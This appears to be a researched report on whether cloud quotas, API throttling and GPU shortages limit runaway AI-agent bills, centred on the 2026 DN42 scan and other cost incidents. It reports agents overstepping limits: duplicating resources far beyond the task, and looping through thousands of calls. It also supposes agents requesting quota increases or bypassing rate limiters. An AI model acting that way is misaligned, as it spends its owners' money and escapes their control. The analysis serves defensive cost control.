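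Managed databases can also carry licence fees. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS for SQL Server pricing*, customers can pay for the machine and the licence separately, and Microsoft charges for at least four vCPUs per licence, even if the database is very small. At the EC2 rate for the Enterprise edition, that minimum would be $1.68 an hour, or $1,212 a month, before the cost of the machine.

A managed machine-learning endpoint is a model that the provider keeps running on rented machines to answer requests. It costs money even when idle. SageMaker has separate quotas for these machines, so a customer who has left the EC2 GPU quota at 0 still needs to check SageMaker's.

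Outside sellers set the prices of marketplace software. A vCPU quota may limit how many machines can run a product, but it doesn't limit the seller's hourly fee, and some products don't run on the customer's machines. The only general limit on the cost of a purchase is the price of the most expensive product that the agent's permissions let it buy.

Storage and data transfer are two more lines that vCPU quotas don't limit, though Google Cloud does cap total disk capacity in each region.

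#### Commitments

Providers offer discounts to customers who commit to one or three years of use. In the formula for machines, T is the time until somebody notices and shuts them down. With a commitment, T is the length of the contract, so deleting every machine a minute later doesn't reduce the bill.

Under an AWS Savings Plan, a customer commits to spending a set amount per hour. Holori lists a one-year, no-upfront rate of $112.15 an hour for the B300 machine. An agent that bought a plan of that size would commit its owner to about $982,000 over the year, even if the account had no GPU quota and could never launch the machine. The plan would cover other compute usage, but a small account wouldn't have nearly enough to use up the commitment.

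Reserved Instances are a similar discount on particular types of machine, but they do have a quota. AWS lets a customer buy up to 20 a month in each region, or in each zone for reservations tied to a zone, whatever the size or price of the machine. Holori lists a one-year Savings Plan rate of $34.68 an hour for the H100 machine. If a Reserved Instance cost the same, 20 of them would cost about $6.1 million over the year.

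AWS blocks some other large purchases by default. Capacity Blocks reserve GPU machines for a fixed period, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* says that the customer pays the whole reservation fee when scheduling one. Reserving a server with 72 B200 GPUs for one day costs $18,286. AWS Fundamentals lists a default quota of 0 for both Capacity Blocks and Dedicated Hosts, which are physical servers reserved for one customer. On-demand capacity reservations cost the same as running the machines and count against the ordinary vCPU quota, so they don't raise the maximum spend under default quotas.

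A Google Cloud customer can commit to spending a minimum amount of money without any quota. The other kind of commitment, to use particular resources, first requires quota for the commitment itself and for the vCPUs, GPUs or local disks it covers.

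## Would default quotas have limited the recorded runaway bills?

A default quota of 5 vCPUs would have blocked every machine in the best-documented case of 2026, in which an AI agent ran up a $6,531 AWS bill in about a day. It would have made almost no difference to the larger bills reported that year, which came mostly from calls to language models. Some of those larger bills didn't involve a runaway agent, although headlines and summaries tend to group them with the ones that did.

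### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the routing technology used on the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 asked DN42's volunteers for help registering. In the message, reproduced in Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the sender described itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

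The operator had given the agent full access to AWS. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent chose five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 vCPUs and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth. It added some Lambda functions and load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. The plan was to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare. By community estimates, a rented server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

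The agent deployed all this with CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds a set of resources, called a stack, from a template. It then applied the same template repeatedly, and AWS built duplicate stacks.

About a day later, the operator noticed several charges on a credit card and stopped the agent. About an hour after that, an email to DN42's mailing list gave the bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894, waiving 71% of the bill.

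The evidence is thin. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, notes that it comes from Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's own statements. The original request and the email are either behind a sign-in or missing from the public archive. Lan Tian gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place. One DN42 member suspected a scam on the first day, before anyone had asked for money, and some Hacker News commenters couldn't tell whether the story was real.

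### Testing the bill against the quota

M8g machines count against AWS's quota for standard families. With a quota of 5 vCPUs per region, the agent couldn't have started even one 48-vCPU machine. Using more regions wouldn't have helped, because each machine has to fit within the quota of the region where it runs. If all five machines ran in one region, the account's quota there was at least 240 vCPUs.

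InfoQ and Kelly don't explain how the account's quota got so high. AWS may have raised it automatically as usage grew, the operator may have requested an increase, or an agent with full access could have requested one itself. In established organisations, applied quotas can end up far above the defaults. In Red Hat's ticket *Increase AWS quota in all enabled regions*, the on-demand quota for the G and VT families, which is 0 by default, is already 64 vCPUs. The ticket proposes a script to raise it to 256 in every region the company uses.

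The size of the bill also gives a clue about the DN42 account. An m8g.12xlarge has 12 times as many vCPUs as an m8g.xlarge, and at 12 times the m8g.xlarge's Northern Virginia price, it costs about $2.15 an hour. The table compares a day's use of these machines with the original bill.

| Running for 24 hours | vCPUs | Cost | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One m8g.xlarge, the largest M8g size that fits in a quota of 5 | 4 | $4 | 0.1% |
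| One m8g.12xlarge | 48 | $52 | 0.8% |
| One stack of five | 240 | $258 | 4% |
| 24 machines, the most that fit in a quota of 1,152 | 1,152 | $1,241 | 19% |
| 126 machines | 6,048 | $6,514 | Almost 100% |

The five machines in the agent's design account for only 4% of the bill. If machines alone made up the rest, about 25 copies of the stack would have had to run all day. If the agent added copies steadily, it would have needed about 50, since the average copy would have run for only 12 hours. Even 25 copies would take some 6,000 vCPUs, over five times the figure in AWS's FAQs.

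That isn't impossible. The agent could have spread the copies over several regions, or the machines could have run for longer than a day. Stopping an agent doesn't stop the machines it has launched, so they may have kept running while the operator worked out what had happened.

Network traffic could also account for much of the bill. At an assumed price of $0.05 per gigabyte for outgoing data, a single stack sending 20 gigabits per second would cost $450 an hour and reach $6,531 in about 14 hours. But neither InfoQ nor Kelly reports that the agent scanned at that speed, and the operator blamed the duplicated machines, load balancers and functions. Without a breakdown of the bill, it's hard to choose between these explanations.

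The default quota would have prevented most of the cost if the money was spent on machines. The agent could have run only one m8g.xlarge in each of the 17 regions that AWS enables automatically, for $73 a day in total. If the money was spent on traffic, the quota would have helped less directly, by limiting how many machines could send data, though even a small machine can send a lot. The agent could also have kept duplicating load balancers and functions, which don't count against the vCPU quota.

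A much higher quota would also have stopped the duplication. With a quota of 240 vCPUs, AWS would have launched the first stack and refused the machines in the second, limiting the cost of machines to $258 a day. The operator would still have had every machine in the agent's extravagant design. So a quota close to what the task needs can work well against a loop that keeps creating machines. A quota also acts immediately, as Kelly notes, whereas spending alerts wait for billing data.

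It's harder to know what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have chosen a small machine, which was apparently all the job required. But quota error messages often include another option, which is to increase the quota. KX's *Common Errors when Deploying with IaC*, a support page for a database product, reproduces one such message from a deployment that needed 142 vCPUs in an account with 5 available. An agent with full access to AWS might have tried to get the increase.

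### Bills from stolen access

Alongside the DN42 scan, InfoQ describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 bill for one day's use of Amazon Bedrock. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. It had experimented with a Bedrock chatbot using existing access keys. Attackers extracted those keys from one of its EC2 machines and used them to call Claude, Anthropic's language model.

The keys gave full access to Bedrock. AWS had also removed the setting that required customers to turn on each model separately, so every model was available. The agency had meant to use Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and expected to pay less than $100. As with DN42, the first warning was the charge on a credit card. InfoQ doesn't mention a refund.

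This case didn't involve a runaway agent, despite the article's title. An instance quota wouldn't have reduced the bill either, because Bedrock use doesn't count against instance quotas.

Stolen access also accounts for some much larger bills. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published in November 2026 by the security company Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group, describes criminals who take over companies' accounts to use or resell their access to language models. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some of the cases. Markovic's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) puts the largest bills at up to $1 million.

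Controls on new resources can miss this kind of spending, as a 2024 incident shows. According to Krebs on Security (2024), AWS detected an exposed key belonging to the security firm Permiso and restricted it. The restrictions stop a flagged key from creating new cloud resources, much as a quota of 0 would, but the attackers could still use Bedrock. AWS only later extended its response to Bedrock.

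Google Cloud has had similar cases. Tom's Hardware reported on a customer named Davies, who woke up to an $18,000 bill despite having set a $7 budget. An attacker had found a web service that Davies had published months earlier and sent it 60,000 requests, which Google's proxy signed with Davies's API key. Google had already charged A$10,000 to Davies's credit card by the time a budget alert arrived the next morning. The attacker didn't need to create a machine because the service already existed.

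Davies's bill also went far past a $1,400 spending cap. A cap, like a quota, protects customers only if it isn't raised without their knowledge. Finout's *What the Latest AI Cost Disasters Are Teaching FinOps Teams* (2026) describes a Google policy of automatically raising a project's cap to $100,000 once the account is over a month old and has spent more than $1,000 in total. Finout, which sells cost-tracking software, adds that Google reimbursed the victims named in press reports that spring. One of them, the head of a small startup, had a bill that reached $10,000 in 30 minutes.

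### The $30,141 Bedrock bill

*Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026), an article in The Register, describes another Bedrock bill, of $30,141.33 in April 2026. The reader who owed it had been trying out Claude Opus, a larger and more expensive model than Haiku. The bill is often described as the work of a runaway agent, but the article doesn't say what the reader was using the model for. It also mentions no theft.

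The reader had set up AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection 33 days before first using Bedrock, with a threshold of $100 and a 40% rise. It never sent an alert because AWS bills Claude through its Marketplace, which that tool doesn't cover. Promotional credits hid the problem for weeks by paying for the first $8,026.54 of use. AWS sent no notice when they ran out, so the first warning was the invoice. An AWS spokesperson replied that another tool, AWS Budgets, does cover Bedrock charges on the Marketplace. Speed doesn't report a refund.

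Two PulseAugur summaries, both written by a language model, list Speed's article as a source but give a cause that isn't in it. *AWS user faces $30K bill from runaway Claude agent* attributes the bill to runaway usage by an agent. *AWS Bedrock user hit with $30K bill from Claude AI agent loop* adds that the agent was stuck in a recursive loop while generating commercial software. Finout says only that the customer "ran a few experiments". The reader may have been running an agent, but the published evidence doesn't justify counting this case as a runaway agent.

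Instance quotas would have made no difference, whatever the cause. The reader also paid $675.07 for AWS infrastructure that month, which may have included machines, but that is less than a third of what a new account can spend on ordinary machines within the default quotas.

AWS has since added controls aimed at this kind of spending. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* reports that at the start of December AWS announced budgets for AI use and cost estimates for individual agents on its AgentCore platform.

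### Agents that overspent without launching machines

A clearer example of a runaway loop comes from a financial-services company that had deployed an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. Mandiant included the case in a study of AI risks, which Pogorelec (2026) covered in September in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) explains what went wrong in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. The loop disrupted live transactions and involved no attacker.

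Each call cost about $3.33 on average, and the agent made at least 250 a minute. A cap on how many machines it could hold wouldn't have slowed those calls, but a rate limit might have. At 100 requests a minute, one bad record could still have led to 6,000 calls in an hour, costing about $20,000, but the company would have had more time to notice.

The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* attributes the overspend to choosing an expensive model by default and leaving the guardrails off. The job used Claude Sonnet. The same number of tokens on Haiku would have cost a third as much, or about $600,000. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, nobody noticed the spending for nearly five months. This bill was also for model use, and Amazon was unlikely to be short of machines.

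### Could a token quota have helped?

Bedrock's per-minute token quotas do apply to model use. The table estimates each customer's average rate of token use, again assuming a price of $10 per million tokens and taking "nearly five months" to be 150 days.

| Bill | Period | Average cost per hour | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,141 for Claude on Bedrock | April 2026 | $42 | 70,000 |
| $1.8 million for Amazon's failed job | Nearly 5 months | $500 | 833,000 |
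| $14,000 on the agency's stolen keys | 1 day | $583 | 972,000 |
| $100,000 in one of Mandiant's theft cases | 1 day | $4,167 | 6.9 million |

A quota of 100,000 tokens a minute on a single model would have cut the agency's loss from $14,000 to $1,440. The same quota might not have reduced the $30,141 bill at all, because the reader spent the money slowly. It would have had no effect on steady use, though it might have delayed some of the work if the reader used Claude in short bursts. Jamison's typical maximum of 10 million tokens a minute wouldn't have reduced any of these bills.

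Default quotas would probably have given less protection than these figures suggest, because the agency's keys worked with every model and the attackers could have switched models whenever they reached one model's quota. Neither InfoQ nor Speed gives the accounts' token quotas, so it is unclear whether they were still at their defaults.

### Launches that quotas stopped

These cases can't show how often quotas prevent runaway bills, because people rarely report launches that a quota blocked. At the default quotas, a new AWS account can run at most about $1,000 of on-demand machines a day across the regions enabled from the start. A one-day bill of several thousand dollars for on-demand machines must therefore come from an account with higher quotas or more regions. DN42 became news partly because its operator had such an account.

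Most of the recorded refusals blocked work that somebody wanted. KX's customer had chosen to install the database, whose 142 vCPUs would have cost about $4,600 a month at the m8g price. Druva's *DRaaS deployment with CloudFormation fails with a Create Failed error* describes a backup product that customers deploy from a template, as the DN42 agent did with its scan. The deployment can fail on a new account because, Druva explains, Amazon limits the number of instances at first to prevent mistakes. Both pages confirm that low quotas can block automated deployments, but their advice is for customers trying to get past the quota.

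When a quota stops an unwanted launch, the operator may not find out. The agent receives an error and perhaps tries something else or gives up. AWS could count the launches its quotas refuse each day, but it couldn't tell from that count which came from runaway agents and which came from customers who needed a larger machine.

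## Does API throttling slow an agent that keeps creating resources?

API throttling usually delays an agent by seconds or minutes. If quota and capacity allowed, a loop in one AWS region could start 125 machines in its first minute by requesting them one at a time, or 1,120 by requesting them in bulk. It could then keep adding two per second. Throttling does not stop machines that are already running.

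### The token bucket

AWS and Azure both limit request rates with an algorithm called the token bucket. The bucket is a counter that starts with a fixed number of tokens, and each request removes one. If no tokens are left, the provider refuses the request. New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full again. (They have nothing to do with the tokens of text that language models process.)

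If a full bucket holds b tokens and gains r tokens a second, the most requests that can succeed in t seconds is:

N(t) = b + r × t

The bucket size b limits the size of a burst, and the refill rate r limits the long-run pace of requests. In an example from AWS, a bucket holds 100 tokens and gains 20 a second. A program can make 100 requests at once and then 20 a second, or 300 in ten seconds.

Google Cloud's rate quotas refill all at once, at fixed times. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits* gives the example of a project that uses up its quota at 10:00:15 and has to wait until 10:01:00. An agent calling the API in a loop can therefore use one minute's quota just before the refill and the next minute's just after it, so its largest burst is twice the per-minute quota.

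### Limits on creating machines

The table below gives the published limits, including those for both rounds of Azure's throttling. The Azure Resource Manager figures come from Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*. A scale set is a group of virtual machines that Azure manages together.

| Provider | What counts | Bucket size | Refill | Applies to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
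| AWS EC2 | Launch requests | 5 | 2 a second | Account and region |
| AWS EC2 | Machines launched | 1,000 | 2 a second | Account and region |
| Azure Resource Manager | All write requests | 200 | 10 a second | Subscription, identity and region |
| Azure compute service | Requests to create a machine | 1,500 | 500 a minute | Subscription and region |
| Azure compute service | Requests to create a scale set | 375 | 125 a minute | Subscription and region |
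| Google Compute Engine | Write requests, weighted by complexity | No published default | Full quota every minute | Project and region |

The EC2 figures come from AWS's guide for its European Sovereign Cloud, and the Azure compute figures come from the Chinese edition of Microsoft's guide, so limits elsewhere may differ. Limits also vary between customers. AWS raises throttling limits on request but advises customers to ask for no more than three times their current limit. Microsoft says free and trial customers may have lower limits.

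Azure's throttling slows an agent that creates resources in a loop much less than it used to. Microsoft's *ARM Throttling* describes Azure Service Operator, a tool that can recheck and reapply each resource it manages every 15 minutes. Under the old limit of 600 write requests an hour in a region, the tool could be throttled when managing about 150 resources. Microsoft began moving subscriptions to the current limits in 2024, and a loop can now make 600 write requests in 40 seconds.

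### How many machines in one minute, and in ten?

The next table shows the most machines a loop could start in one region, ignoring resource quotas and capacity. The Google Cloud row assumes a write quota of 600 units a minute. Google Cloud counts each request to create a machine as 6 units, so that quota would cover 100 of these requests a minute. The bulk figures for Azure assume scale sets of 100 machines each.

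| | One per request, first minute | One per request, ten minutes | In bulk, first minute | In bulk, ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 125 | 1,205 | 1,120 | 2,200 |
| Azure, one identity | 800 | About 6,000 | 37,500 | 150,000 |
| Google Cloud | 100 | 1,000 | At least 8,000 | Depends on how fast each batch finishes |

On AWS, the loop can make 5 requests immediately and 120 more over the next minute. On Azure, the Resource Manager limit applies first, allowing 200 requests at once and 600 a minute after that. After about eight minutes, the compute service's bucket is also empty, and its refill rate of 500 requests a minute becomes the limit.

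The Azure figures for single requests are upper limits. An agent may create a separate network interface for each machine, and Azure's network service accepts only 1,000 write requests every five minutes. That would reduce the ten-minute total to 2,000 machines.

All these limits apply separately to each region. Across the 17 regions that AWS enables automatically, a loop making bulk requests could start 19,040 machines in a minute. On Azure, each identity gets its own Resource Manager allowance, so an agent that can create more identities can make more requests, up to a subscription-wide limit of 15 times the individual one. However, all the identities share the compute service's limit.

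Many agents would never make requests fast enough to be throttled. An agent that takes five seconds to choose and carry out each action makes 12 requests a minute, about a tenth of what EC2 allows. Throttling matters more when the agent writes a script that makes requests in a loop, or when several agents share an account. The financial-services agent made 15,000 API calls in under an hour. If those had been EC2 launch requests, throttling would have stretched them over about two hours.

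### When one request creates many machines

A single EC2 launch request can create 1,000 machines, so AWS uses a second bucket to limit machines as well as requests. If a loop requests k machines at a time, the most it can start in t seconds is the smaller of k × (5 + 2t) and 1,000 + 2t.

Requesting nine machines at a time is enough to reach the second limit within the first minute. Both buckets refill at two tokens a second, so bulk requests give the loop a one-time head start of 995 machines but no faster pace afterwards. Once empty, the machine bucket takes over eight minutes to refill completely.

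AWS doesn't count machines this way for every operation. It lists no such bucket for RequestSpotInstances, one of the ways to ask for spot machines. A customer can make 50 of these requests at once and 5 a second after that. Restarting stopped machines has its own machine bucket, with the same size and refill rate as the one for launches.

On Google Cloud, an agent can create thousands of machines with no more of its request quota than it would use to create one. A bulk request can create up to 5,000 identical machines, according to Google Cloud's *About bulk creation of VMs*, and uses the same 6 units of quota as a request for one. Resizing a managed group of machines uses 1 unit, so an agent uses less quota by adding 100 machines to a group than by creating a single machine separately. Google recommends both methods to customers who want to make fewer requests.

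Google does have other limits on large batches. A project can have at most 8,000 machines being created at once. Another quota limits how many operations can be in progress at the same time. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine concurrent operation quotas* puts the default at 500 per region for most operations, but creating machines has a different limit, which Google doesn't publish. These caps make a loop wait for earlier machines to finish starting, but they don't count machines that have already started, which only the allocation quota limits.

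### Why a throttled loop keeps going

An agent may not notice that a provider has throttled it. Programs usually call cloud APIs through client libraries, and AWS's libraries automatically retry requests that fail because of throttling. They wait longer after each failure, a method called exponential backoff. AWS's Python library, for example, doubles the wait each time. Many libraries also add a random delay, called jitter, so that programs throttled at the same moment don't all retry at once.

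If a library waits 1, 2 and then 4 seconds between attempts, it retries the request three times within seven seconds. In that time, EC2 adds 14 tokens to a bucket that holds only 5. Unless other programs are taking the tokens, one of the retries will almost certainly succeed, and the agent's code will receive a successful response after a delay.

Libraries eventually stop retrying. AWS's *Retry behavior* covers two settings that apply across its libraries, the retry mode and the maximum number of attempts. AWS's standard mode has a retry quota, which limits a client's total retrying. Some AWS libraries used to keep retrying through long outages, and AWS scheduled a change for November 2026 that makes them fail sooner by default. When a library stops retrying, it returns the error to the agent, which can start the loop again.

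AWS recommends adding delays or retries, matched to the token bucket's refill rate, to scripts that hit the throttling limit while launching many machines. A script that follows this advice still launches every machine, a little later. A runaway loop with the same retry code will do the same, because the bucket refills without anyone's approval.

When Azure throttles a program, it returns an error with the number of seconds to wait. If the program tries again too early, Azure refuses the request and sets a new wait, so an agent that ignores the number could stay blocked for as long as it keeps trying. Under Azure's current limits, though, the wait is a minute or less, compared with five minutes under the old ones.

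### Effects on other software in the account

A loop that uses up a shared request limit also delays everyone else who depends on that limit. On EC2, requests from the web console, command-line tools and third-party software all count towards the account's limits. If an agent uses every launch token in a region, the company's scaling software may be unable to add machines there when traffic rises.

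Google Cloud warns that careless retries can harm all the other systems in a project. It suggests giving each application its own project, or adding a limiter to the program so that one client can't use the whole quota. The limiter is easy to add to an agent's tools, but an agent that can write its own scripts may bypass it.

Throttling can do more harm than the size of the limit suggests. GitLab's *Investigate and possibly improve response to GCP API rate limiting* describes what happened after the company's Google Cloud quota for read requests fell to 2,000 per 100 seconds. GitLab calculated that throughput should have stayed at or above 20% of its previous level, but the number of automated build and test jobs running fell below 10%. It suspected that one of its tools wasn't backing off properly between retries. An agent's loop could cause the same kind of shortage for other software in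 its project, although no agent was involved in this case.

Whether a loop can also interfere with the cleanup depends on the provider. EC2 counts each type of request separately, so launching many machines doesn't use up the tokens for terminating them. The machine bucket for terminations also holds 1,000 tokens but refills faster, at 20 a second, so an operator could terminate the 2,200 machines from the ten-minute example in about a minute. Azure has separate buckets for creating and deleting machines, and at the Resource Manager level each identity has its own buckets.

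Google Cloud's older regional quota counts machine creations and deletions together, and the newer one covers all regional writes that don't have a separate quota. An agent that keeps creating machines may therefore use up quota that an operator needs to delete them, so it makes sense to revoke the agent's access first.

### What the delay is worth

If every machine costs p dollars an hour and none of them stops, a throttled loop's total bill after t hours is:

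p × (b × t + r × t² / 2)

Here r is the number of machines added per hour, which is 7,200 on EC2. A loop that launches m8g.xlarge machines one at a time, at $0.1795 an hour each, costs $18 after ten minutes and $647 after an hour. So throttling helps most when a person or an alarm acts within minutes. If someone stops the loop after ten minutes but leaves its 1,205 machines running, those machines cost $216 an hour, or about $5,200 a day.

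An agent will usually reach its quota before throttling saves much money. In a new AWS account with a quota of 5 vCPUs, the agent can run at most five machines, and the request bucket lets it launch all five at once. With the FAQ quota of 1,152 vCPUs, it could launch 288 m8g.xlarge machines in 142 seconds, requesting one at a time. That delay saves about $1 from a daily bill of $1,241, compared with launching them all at the start.

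Under EC2's API rate limits, the DN42 agent could have launched 126 machines in about a minute, enough to account for almost its whole bill. Throttling would not have reduced the cost of running them for the rest of the day.

Throttling is weakest against expensive purchases, because a request for a costly machine uses no more tokens than a request for a cheap one. An agent with enough quota for a single 8-GPU B300 machine can start spending $142 an hour with its first request. EC2's bucket for buying Reserved Instances holds 5 tokens and gains 5 a second, so an agent could use up the monthly quota of 20 purchases in three seconds. If those purchases were for the large GPU machines in the earlier example, they would commit the agent's owner to about $6.1 million.

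## Do GPU shortages stop an agent before its quota does?

In a new AWS account, the quota stops an agent first, because the default GPU quota is 0 even when AWS has hardware free. Once an account has GPU quota, a shortage may well keep the agent from getting the newest chips, as often happened in 2026. Shortages are much less likely to block ordinary CPU machines. Shortages can also end without warning, while the quota stays at the level somebody set.

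### Two conditions for one launch

A launch needs both room under the quota and free hardware. Suppose a customer has a quota of Q machines of some type and already runs u of them, and the provider has C(t) free at time t. The customer can then add at most:

min(Q − u, C(t))

The customer can look up Q and u, but C(t) changes from hour to hour, and the customer usually discovers it by trying to launch an instance.

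A GPU shortage can affect a single zone, while a quota can cover a whole region. Google Cloud warns that a regional quota doesn't guarantee machines in any particular zone, and advises customers to try another zone if one has none available. An agent can do that under its existing quota.

It isn't always clear whether a quota or a shortage caused a failure. In *Failing to create VM instance with GPU*, zakaria47fs reported having a Google Cloud quota of one GPU and trying several zones at different times, only to get an error that the machine was "currently unavailable". That sounds like a shortage, but someone replied to ask whether the global GPU quota had gone up too. The same request might have worked the next day if the cause was a shortage, but waiting would not have helped if it was the global quota.

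### How scarce were GPUs in 2026?

On-demand GPUs became hard to find in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an on-demand price of $2.20–3.00 for January and marks February, March and April as sold out. Contract prices rose over the same period from $1.50–2.05 to $2.10–2.70.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a search for 64 H100 or H200 GPUs in which half the providers had none left. It also reports customers competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for B200 spot machines on AWS. At that rate, an eight-GPU machine costs $112 an hour, almost the same as the on-demand list price of $113.93. The usual discount for spot machines, which AWS can take back, had nearly vanished.

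*ShuntServe* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured spot availability in AWS's Oregon region from 13 to 18 March. H100 machines were available 28.64% of the time, or about 41 of the 144 hours. The researchers never managed to get a B200 machine. Availability was often steadier for machines with smaller GPUs (the A10G, L4 and L40S), and some were available when the A100, H100 and B200 machines weren't. These figures cover only spot machines, which run on leftover hardware, so on-demand customers may have found more machines available.

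Runpod, which rents out GPUs, tells customers to plan weeks or months ahead for H100s, H200s, B200s and B300s. The company has a commercial interest in early bookings, but its advice fits the other evidence.

AWS's own AI chips were scarce too. According to Amazon, Trainium2 had largely sold out and Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed. Customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4, about 18 months before its broad release.

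In July, Fortune (2026) reported a forecast by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that the company would not have enough capacity to meet all its demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026) quotes him as saying in October that 2026 was sold out and 2027 largely so. But he was talking about "the big chunks", and added that AWS always leaves some capacity for on-demand customers.

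A runaway agent can run up a very large bill with little GPU capacity. One 8-GPU B300 machine costs $102,540 a month, and even a small on-demand reserve could supply one. An agent with GPU quota may therefore still find a machine when AWS is reported to be sold out.

### Ordinary machines

CPU machines were easier to get, but they became harder to get as the year went on. The Tom's Hardware article *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers as agentic AI crunch* reports that in May AWS told its engineers to waste less CPU capacity so that customers would have enough. Engineers who used to get machines within hours said they were waiting days.

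Those waits were inside Amazon. Dong reports in *Agentic AI新趋势* that AWS responded that it could still meet the vast majority of demand from internal and external customers. A consultant who helps companies use AWS had seen no shortage of the CPU capacity that customers had committed to by contract, but spot machines had become harder to get in bulk.

By November, the shortage had reached some on-demand customers. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) mentions practitioners who struggled to get ordinary EC2 machines, and similar limits at other providers. In Stevens's *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (2026), an executive at the software company ScaleOps said in December that the shortage had spread to CPUs and memory, and that capacity customers had already paid for was sitting idle.

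None of this gives a failure rate for on-demand CPU launches, so it's hard to say how often an agent would hit a shortage. The risk probably depends heavily on how much capacity the agent wants. An agent with the default AWS quota is looking for one 4-vCPU machine per region and can choose from nine instance families. An agent trying to fill a quota of 1,152 vCPUs with a single machine type is more likely to hit a shortage partway through.

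The DN42 agent got its 48-vCPU machines in May 2026, the same month AWS was reportedly telling its own engineers to save CPU capacity. Tight capacity didn't prevent that launch, but the default quota would have.

### Reservations, Capacity Blocks and flex-start

Customers who can't get GPUs through an ordinary launch have other options, and some of them let an agent commit money in advance.

On AWS, the options for securing GPUs include capacity reservations and prepaid Capacity Blocks. With Google's flex-start option, a customer requests GPUs and waits until Google can supply them. The machines then run for up to seven days.

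| How the customer gets GPUs | Quota it uses | Money committed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS on-demand | vCPU quota for the GPU family | No |
| AWS spot | Separate spot quota for the family | No |
| AWS on-demand capacity reservation | Same quota as on-demand machines | No, but charges continue until somebody cancels it |
| AWS Capacity Block | Separate quotas for each machine series | Yes, the whole fee |
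| Google on-demand | Standard quota for the GPU model, plus the global GPU quota; not offered for H200, B200, GB200 or GB300 | No |
| Google spot or flex-start | Preemptible quota for the GPU model | No |
| Google resource-based commitment | Quota for the commitment and for the GPUs in it | Yes, for one or three years |

AWS's on-demand P quota covers both P5 and P6-B300 machines, but its Capacity Block quotas are separate for each series. AWS Fundamentals lists Capacity Block quotas for P5, P6-B200, P6-B300 and other series, each with a limit for the account and another for the organisation. If a customer raises only the P5 quotas, an agent can't reserve a P6-B300 machine.

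But these quotas limit the number of blocks regardless of price, so an agent with a quota of one and permission to buy can commit its owner to the full fee with a single purchase. The default quota of 0 protects against this, and a customer who raises it for a planned training run has good reason to leave the purchase to a person.

Google Cloud says its preemptible quota for the RTX PRO 6000 covers both spot and flex-start machines. If a team requests that quota for cheap, interruptible work, its agent may also be able to use flex-start. Flex-start machines have a seven-day run limit, unlike ordinary machines, but seven days would still cost about $19,000 at AWS's price for an 8-GPU B200 machine.

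An agent could buy an AWS Savings Plan or a Google spend-based commitment even if every GPU in the region were in use, because neither requires available hardware.

### Does a shortage make the quota unimportant?

GPU shortages sometimes stop an agent before its quota does when it needs the newest chips. An agent looking for a B200 spot machine in Oregon during those six days in March would have got nothing, whatever its quota. The quota still matters for CPU machines and smaller GPUs, because that hardware is often available. For example, the G-family quota that Red Hat's ticket proposed to raise covers the smaller GPUs that Jeong and colleagues found steadier.

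Even when chips are scarce, an agent can get a machine if capacity opens up briefly. It can keep trying overnight, when its owner is asleep and other customers may have released machines. EC2's request limit allows two attempts a second, so the agent could claim an H100 machine almost as soon as one became free.

Programs can also search for available GPUs during a shortage. The scheduling system in *SkyNomad* (2026) tests regions by starting a GPU machine and terminating it immediately. It repeats the test every two hours because availability tends to stay stable for about that long. At AWS's on-demand H100 price and 60-second minimum charge, each successful test would cost 92 cents.

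Such tests are fairly accurate. *Ding-Dong Ditch* (2026) used 336,033 spot requests on AWS and Azure to compare successful test requests with the number of machines running. The two counts matched exactly at 77% of measurement points on AWS and 89% on Azure. The tests also detected changes in capacity before those changes led to interruptions or recoveries. These tools help people run jobs cheaply, but an agent with enough quota could use the same method.

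After launch, a new shortage may end a run on a spot machine, because AWS can reclaim the machine with two minutes' notice. An on-demand machine keeps running when hardware becomes scarce again. If an agent waits three days for an on-demand H100 machine and then leaves it on for the remaining 27 days of the month, the shortage reduces the bill by 10%, from $39,629 to $35,666.

Shortages can increase what an agent could later spend, because they give customers a reason to request more quota. A team that can't predict which region will have GPUs may ask for quota in several. Suppose it gets approval for one B300 machine in each of five AWS regions, expecting to find at most one. If that holds during the shortage, the agent can spend at most $142 an hour. If all five regions later have a machine free, it can spend $712 an hour, or about $17,000 a day. AWS has no equivalent of Google Cloud's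 global GPU quota to prevent that increase.

GPU supply can return quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in late 2026, the same year SemiAnalysis listed on-demand GPUs as sold out. The unsold servers may have been outside AWS, so the report doesn't show that AWS had spare B300 machines. But a customer can't rely on the shortage lasting as long as Jassy predicted.

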